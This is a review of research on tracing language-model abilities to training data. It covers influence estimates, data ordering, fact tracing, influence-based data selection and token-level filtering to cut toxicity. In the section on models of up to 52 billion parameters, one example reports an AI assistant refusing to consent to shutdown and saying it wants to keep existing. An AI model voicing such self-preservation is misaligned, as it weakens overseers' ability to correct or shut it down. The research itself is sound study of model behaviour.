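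Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, tracked how training blocks affected a 152-million-parameter model as it learned arithmetic. They trained the model from scratch on equal amounts of web text and synthetic arithmetic. The arithmetic came in four formats: worked examples, isolated facts such as "88 × 2 = 176", instructions in words, and code. Some training problems required multiplying and then adding, but none required adding and then multiplying, as all 200 test problems did.

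MAGIC scores for full training runs had failed to predict the results of retraining in a smaller model, so the experiment used four windows of 100 training steps each. Each window started from a saved checkpoint and used 25,600 blocks of 512 tokens that the model hadn't yet seen. The model was retrained 48 times on each window, each time without a random 1% of the blocks. The third column of the table gives the standard deviation of the resulting changes in test loss.

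| Problems solved at the start | Test loss with all blocks | Typical change in loss | Change relative to loss | LDS of MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 200 | 0.342 | 0.000266 | 0.08% | 0.991 |
| 17 of 200 | 0.101 | 0.000227 | 0.22% | 0.863 |
| 89 of 200 | 0.0067 | 0.0000767 | 1.14% | 0.992 |
| 174 of 200 | 0.00055 | 0.00000609 | 1.11% | 0.991 |

The typical change in loss fell 44-fold between the first window and the last, but Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues point out that the loss itself fell about 600-fold. The effect of the deletions relative to the loss therefore rose and then levelled off, so the 44-fold fall doesn't show that the data stop mattering once the model has the skill. The learning rate was the same in all four windows, so it can't explain either trend. The measurements cover only the effect at the end of each window, not how much a block from the first window still mattered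 to the finished model.

#### Sensitive and helpful data

Before the skill appeared, worked examples were 2.8 times as common among the most helpful 5% of blocks as in the whole window, and 2.6 times as common among the most harmful 5%. Isolated facts were similarly overrepresented in both groups, especially while the skill was forming. A format's high share of the most helpful blocks therefore means that its individual blocks have large effects, but doesn't show that the format helps overall. By the last window, all the formats were closer to their normal shares.

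Web text also seemed to become more important, and worked examples less so, in smaller models that had finished training. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues treat this as an artefact. Those models had already seen every arithmetic block but none of the web blocks, so the comparison could not separate the effect of the type of text from the effect of its being new to the model. The four windows in the table avoid this problem because all their blocks were new to the model.

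To measure net benefit, they started from the checkpoint that solved 17 problems, removed 3,200 blocks and trained on the rest for eight epochs, with three seeds per condition. On average, the models solved 148 of the 200 problems after random deletion, 144 without verbal instructions, 139 without code, 126 without isolated facts and none without worked examples. The zero is hard to interpret because only the worked examples used the test's format. Removing any one arithmetic format also reduced arithmetic's share of the training set from 50% to 43%, which random deletion didn't. That probably explains little of the loss from removing isolated facts, since removing verbal instructions reduced the share equally but lowered the score by only four problems.

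The rankings of single blocks hardly carried over to other runs. When only the batch size, the optimiser or a damping setting changed, rank correlations for the same blocks ranged from −0.01 to 0.09. Certain formats were again overrepresented, however. Chen and colleagues report much more stable rankings across seeds for induction heads, but they describe that check as testing randomness in their attribution procedure, which is less demanding than comparing separate training runs.

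### Data order

If the effect of data depends on when a model sees it, training on the same examples in a different order should produce a different model. In *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025), researchers took three training runs that had gone from easier to harder text and kept only the data used before each run's best checkpoint. Training on this data in random order gave worse results than the original order but better results than training on the full dataset in random order, so part of the benefit had come from leaving out the hardest text. However, the comparison favours the ordered runs because the researchers chose the cutoffs where those runs performed best.

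*Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data* (2025) ordered training text by its estimated influence. It tested several orderings on small training sets. The largest gains over random order were 12.42 percentage points for RoBERTa models and 4.62 for Llama models.

The order of training examples may affect the details of learning more than its overall course. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) compared Pythia models trained in random order with models trained in three orders based on linguistic difficulty. All of them went through the same sequence of phases, but spent different amounts of time in each. Random order made training less stable in small models, and the difference narrowed in larger ones. Sorting by difficulty also changed when each source of text appeared in training, so the experiment can't separate the effect of difficulty from the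 effect of source order.

Earlier data can also change how quickly a model learns from later data. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues pretrained one small model on code and another on web text, with no arithmetic in either dataset, then trained both on the same arithmetic for 800 steps. The model pretrained on code solved 130 of the 200 test problems, while the one pretrained on web text solved 26.

#### Progress towards the final weights

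Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, looked for the most sensitive phases of training without choosing a test. They scored each example by how much its update reduced the squared distance between the current weights and the final ones, and applied this score to 18 Pythia training runs of 143,000 steps. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the average score peaked at around step 40,000. Before step 70,000, at most about 1% of examples moved the weights away from their final values, but by the end 8% to 10% did.

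Literature scored relatively well early in training, and text about science and computing did better later. This shift appeared across model sizes and in most seeds. Changing the data order altered the results somewhat more than changing the initial weights.

A high score doesn't mean that a model needed the example. Because training can follow a curved path, an update that moves the weights away from their final values might still help the model acquire an ability. The scores also depend on the endpoint. Measuring distance to the weights at step 140,000 barely changed the rankings, but using much earlier checkpoints changed them considerably. When Nishida and colleagues instead estimated how examples affected the loss on particular subjects, the shift from literature to science did not appear consistently.

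## Tracing large language models' behaviour to pretraining text

Researchers could check their estimates on Pythia by changing the training text and retraining, but retraining takes too much computation for models with tens of billions of parameters. Even without retraining, ranking a whole pretraining set for a single question takes about as much computation as pretraining itself, as Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) point out in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Most tracing studies therefore score only a sample of the text and process many questions in one pass.

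### Influence in models of up to 52 billion parameters

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* applies EK-FAC to four language models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. The researchers took prompts and completions, many of them from an AI assistant, and usually scanned at least 10 million pretraining sequences for the ones that made each completion more probable.

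A score of 1 means that adding another copy of the sequence to the training set would raise the log-probability of the completion by 1 nat, multiplying its probability by about 2.7. In the largest model, scores above 0.1 were rare, and no sequence scored above 1 for any of the eight completions examined. The researchers conclude that the model had learned these completions from many sequences rather than by memorising a handful.

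The influence was still very uneven. In a model with 22 billion parameters, the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of total positive influence, depending on the completion. But the scan covered millions of sequences, so the top 1% contains tens of thousands. The measure is also crude because it ignores negative influence, which might cancel much of the positive influence from the other sequences.

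The kind of text at the top of the ranking changed with model size. In one exchange, the assistant refused to consent to being shut down and said it would like to continue existing. For the smallest model, the top sequences shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with this answer but were about unrelated subjects, such as an Israeli coalition government. For the largest, they included a science-fiction scene in which a computer called Hal asks why its crew has to leave, and a story about a man close to death in a desert. The change was smaller for simple facts. When the completion named the Consumer Price Index as a measure of inflation, the top sequences for both the smallest and the largest model included some that contained this information.

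The shift away from shared words is easy to see in these examples, but the thematic link is a matter of judgement, because a reader looking for a connection between a long story and a wish to survive will often find one. The researchers also excluded sequences whose influence came from just a few tokens. These often looked irrelevant, and the researchers could not tell whether their scores were errors.

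Even in the largest model, a sequence had a significant influence only if the phrases related to the prompt came before those related to the completion. When the researchers reversed the order, the influence fell to nearly zero. For a prompt about France and the completion "Paris", a helpful text would have to mention France before Paris.

### Procedures for reasoning, documents for facts

Ruis and colleagues used the same kind of estimate to ask whether language models solve simple mathematical problems by recalling answers or by applying a general procedure. They studied two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and scored 5 million pretraining documents of 512 tokens each. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical ones, which involved two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line or linear equations.

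If a model recalled its answers, documents containing them should rank among the most influential, and different problems should depend on different documents. If it applied a procedure, the same documents should help with many problems of the same type. The results for mathematics mostly fit the use of a procedure. A document's influence on one problem usually predicted its influence on others of the same type, but there was no such correlation for most pairs of factual questions.

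| Model | Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 documents | Mathematical questions with the answer in the top 500 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion parameters | 30% | 0% |

A search of part of the sample found answers to individual steps of 13 of the 20 arithmetic problems in documents that ranked outside the top 500. For slope problems, the top 100 included documents that showed how to calculate a slope in code or with a formula for 16 of the 20 problems with the smaller model and all 20 with the larger one.

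Similar wording could also produce correlated scores, so Ruis and colleagues added questions that looked alike but needed no reasoning, such as "The slope of the line is -22. What is the slope of the line?" The scores for these questions were mostly uncorrelated. However, the way the models set out their steps explained part of the correlation between problems that needed reasoning.

A larger uncertainty is that the sample contained only 2.5 billion tokens. The models might rely on rare documents outside it, in which case the general documents would rank highly only because the sample contained nothing more influential. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely for sums with small numbers, which are common in web text. They also left out the influence of fine-tuning data, although fine-tuned versions of the models wrote the answers.

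### Influential text that does not state the fact

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) avoided the sampling problem by scoring the whole training set of a model with 8 billion parameters. The training set contained 365 million passages (160 billion tokens) from C4, a public collection of web text. For each of 5,415 facts, they used TrackStar to find the ten passages with the most influence on the correct answer. They compared these with passages chosen by BM25, a standard search method that matches words and doesn't use the language model.

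The study measured a passage's effect by training the finished model on it for one more step and recording the change in the probability of the correct answer.

| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11% |

BM25 was better than TrackStar at finding passages that stated the fact, but TrackStar's passages had a larger effect. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, sentences known to state the fact raised the answer's probability by 0.52%, while those TrackStar chose raised it by 0.90%.

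Many influential passages seemed to make an answer more likely in general. For example, the model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, and the top passage was about a professor with the same first name. Chang and colleagues suggest that a model without information about a person may base its answer on associations between names and nationalities. Other passages had no apparent connection to the fact, such as a podcast listing that ranked first for Cadillac being founded in Detroit. As models grew and trained for longer, TrackStar's top passages more often stated the fact itself.

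Testing a passage by training the model on it for one extra step favours TrackStar. The step changes the answer's probability roughly in proportion to the dot product of the passage's and the answer's gradients, and TrackStar's score is a corrected version of that product. The test also measures what a passage would add to the finished model rather than what it contributed during training. Fewer of the top passages stated the fact when it was very common, and Chang and colleagues suggest this may be because the model had learned it early.

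### What these studies did not test

None of the three studies deleted influential pretraining text and retrained the model. Their rankings are therefore estimates of influence, and nobody has measured how removing the story about Hal, the slope formulas or the professor's biography would change a model's behaviour.

Each study used a more limited check. The researchers who studied the 52-billion-parameter model compared their estimates with the PBRF, which describes small changes around the trained weights. They expect influence functions to miss larger changes, such as the formation of complex circuits. Chang and colleagues used the extra training step as their check. Ruis and colleagues deleted examples, but only from fine-tuning sets. In one test, they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 8,000 reading-comprehension examples. Accuracy was 57% after they deleted 2,000 random examples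 and 38% after they deleted the 2,000 most influential. They describe the same experiment on pretraining data as extremely expensive.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, used smaller models so that they could retrain them to establish where an ability came from. They trained GPT-2-style models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical construction or fact. If only the model trained on those sentences passed a test item, the sentences had enabled it to pass, and a good attribution method should rank them highly. The top-ranked sentences were relevant on average, but they didn't always contain the construction or fact. The proportion that did varied with the phenomenon, the model size and the method.

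A top-ranked sentence without the construction isn't necessarily a mistake, because it may also have been needed, just as indirect evidence helps small models learn grammar. The comparison shows only that the deleted sentences were needed. To find out whether others were, Sindlinger and colleagues would have to delete the other top-ranked sentences too.

### Choosing text by its estimated effect

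Another way to test estimates is to train a new model on the text they rank highest. *DsDm* (Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry, 2024) uses TRAK to fit linear datamodels that predict how each piece of C4 affects a model's loss on chosen target tasks. It then selects, from about 217 million candidates, the pieces predicted to reduce that loss most. The paper compares this method with random selection and with two methods that look for text resembling a target: a classifier, and DSIR, which matches the frequencies of short word sequences.

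Researchers first selected text separately for each of four tasks and trained 125-million-parameter models on it. These models did at least as well on their target tasks as a larger model trained on random text with ten times as much computation. Text chosen for its resemblance to the task didn't consistently beat random text.

For a broader test, Engstrom and colleagues selected text for three tasks together: SQuAD (reading comprehension), Jeopardy (general knowledge) and LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage). The classifier and DSIR instead selected text resembling books, Wikipedia and other sources that developers consider high-quality. The researchers trained models with 1.3 billion parameters and evaluated them on 15 other benchmarks. The table gives average accuracy by category, with three benchmarks in each. The model in the last column had 1.8 billion parameters and was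 trained with twice the computation.

| Category | Random | Classifier | DSIR | DsDm | Random, twice the computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 54.8% | 55.8% | 54.9% | 54.4% | 56.4% |
| Language understanding | 61.2% | 59.4% | 62.7% | 60.5% | 63.1% |
| Reading comprehension | 27.1% | 27.6% | 27.7% | 33.0% | 29.3% |
| Symbolic problems | 9.0% | 3.4% | 3.8% | 9.4% | 7.2% |
| World knowledge | 29.7% | 31.8% | 26.9% | 34.3% | 35.4% |
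| All 15 benchmarks | 36.3% | 35.6% | 35.2% | 38.3% | 38.3% |

DsDm's gain over random text came entirely from reading comprehension and world knowledge, the categories closest to SQuAD and Jeopardy. On the other nine benchmarks, DsDm scored 41.5% and random text scored 41.7%. The estimates therefore helped with new tasks similar to the targets, but not with language models' abilities in general. The choice of targets doesn't explain why the other methods failed, because neither beat random text when Engstrom and colleagues gave them the same three tasks as targets.

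The text that DsDm selected as useful for a task often looked nothing like the task. SQuAD consists of Wikipedia excerpts with questions, yet the text selected for it included a sofa advertisement that posed a question and a repetitive dictionary entry. Some of the text selected for other tasks looked like nonsense. The text that DsDm ranked lowest for SQuAD also often contained questions and answers, but training on it gave worse results than training on random text. DsDm's selections did better than random selections from the same pool, which is much stronger evidence than a ranking alone that large groups of selected text were useful. It doesn't show that the score for each piece of text was accurate.

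### Tokens, documents and sources

A document's score adds up the effects of all its tokens, which can hide the part that matters. Chang and colleagues suspect that long or repetitive passages sometimes rank highly because many weak connections can add up to a high score.

Coalson, Bae and colleagues (*IF-GUIDE*, 2025) encountered a similar problem when trying to make language models less toxic. They trained Pythia-160M on a billion tokens of web text, used EK-FAC to rank the training examples by their influence on toxic completions, and retrained without the highest-ranked ones. Deleting up to 10% of the examples reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Deleting half reduced it by 33%, but raised perplexity by 21% and lowered accuracy on LAMBADA by 13%.

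They then made several changes. From each score they subtracted the influence on harmless completions, so that common words and punctuation would no longer rank highly. They scored tokens separately and selected about 2% of them, favouring documents with many high-scoring tokens and including the tokens next to these. Finally, they trained new models to minimise

−Σ log p(other tokens) + Σ log p(selected tokens),

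where p is the probability that the model gives each token. The second sum penalises the model for predicting the selected tokens.

Coalson and colleagues measured toxicity by generating 25 continuations of each prompt. Across four models with up to about a billion parameters, the average score of the most toxic continuation fell by a factor of 4.2 to 5.5, and the chance that at least one continuation was toxic fell by a factor of 6.8 to 10.4. For implicit toxicity, such as stereotypes, these factors were only 2.2 and 2.4 in Pythia-1B. The models also became less fluent, especially the larger ones. Perplexity rose from 25.8 to 26.8 in Pythia-160M but from 17.8 to 23.0 in Llama-3.2-1B.

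This doesn't show that switching from documents to tokens caused the improvement, because the scores and the training objective changed at the same time. Penalising a token also does more than removing it, much as rewriting bad medical advice reduced misalignment more than deleting it. Another result in the paper suggests that the document ranking was part of the problem. When Coalson and colleagues used an ordinary toxicity classifier to replace toxic examples with clean text, the average score of Pythia-160M's most toxic continuation fell by 39%, with no loss of fluency on web text. That comparison somewhat favours the classifier, because the same classifier measured the toxicity.

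Rathi and Radford (2026) compare tokens and documents more cleanly in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They trained one classifier to recognise medical tokens and another to recognise medical documents, then used each to filter the pretraining text of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens damaged the models' predictions about biology less than filtering documents did.

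They also calculated how much computation a model trained on unfiltered text would need to predict medical text as well as a filtered model. For the largest models, it would need about a thirtieth of the filtered model's computation if whole documents were filtered, but less than a seven-thousandth if individual tokens were filtered. Short medical passages occur in documents about other subjects, so a document filter has to either leave them in or discard the harmless text around them. The experiment used classifiers instead of influence estimates to choose what to filter, so it shows the advantage of filtering individual tokens but not of finding them through attribution.

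Influence is sometimes better measured over documents or whole sources than over tokens. The slope problems depended on many documents that demonstrate the same procedure, which no single token contains. Developers who set the proportions of a training mixture need to know the effect of whole sources. Ruis and colleagues found that documents from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, were ten times as common among the most influential documents for reasoning as in the training data. But the pattern was similar among the documents with the most negative influence. Removing Stack Exchange would delete both kinds, so the ranking doesn't predict whether reasoning would get better or worse. Matlin and colleagues recommend measuring influence in the units the developer plans to change.

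### Past contribution and future usefulness

Matlin and colleagues argue that developers should use attribution to decide what to train on, but that three claims about data need separate evidence. The first is that certain text contributed to an ability, which an influence estimate can support. The second is why it contributed, which requires comparing rival explanations, such as the text's subject, its structure or the words it shares with the test. The third is that more text of this kind would help, which requires a controlled training experiment. The text that has been most influential so far is not necessarily the best to add next, because a text's usefulness changes during training. A successful experiment doesn't prove the proposed explanation either, because the text may have helped for another reason.

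They value explanations because a ranking applies only to the documents and training run used to produce it. If developers learned that worked calculations in code improve reasoning, they could look for such text in any new collection without calculating influence again. The toxicity experiment shows only that penalising the selected tokens works on one collection of web text. Coalson and colleagues reused those tokens to train other models, but always on the same text, so they did not test whether the property that made the tokens harmful could be recognised in other text.

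The rival view is that methods needing less compute are good enough, such as filtering text with a classifier or by perplexity, or trying several training mixtures directly. Some evidence supports this. Word matching found more passages that stated a fact than TrackStar did, and a toxicity classifier found better documents to remove than EK-FAC did. Compute time matters too, since scoring a billion tokens with Llama-3.2-1B took 145 hours on one high-end GPU. Coalson and colleagues cut this to 7.5 hours by using Pythia-160M and faster calculations, with similar results.

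DsDm is the strongest counterexample, because its selections beat text chosen by resemblance and its scores came from small models. Engstrom and colleagues argue that the computation needed for scoring is minor when the final model is large and developers can reuse the results. But the reported doubling of efficiency counts only the computation for training the final models, and the comparison did not include perplexity filtering.

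Matlin and colleagues propose a test in which one team would derive selection rules from attribution, while others would use perplexity, classifiers or different mixtures. Each team would have the same total computation, including any used to discover its rules. The teams would then train models on text that played no part in the discovery. Matlin and colleagues accept that their position fails if the attribution-based rules do not perform best, but they report no experiments of their own.
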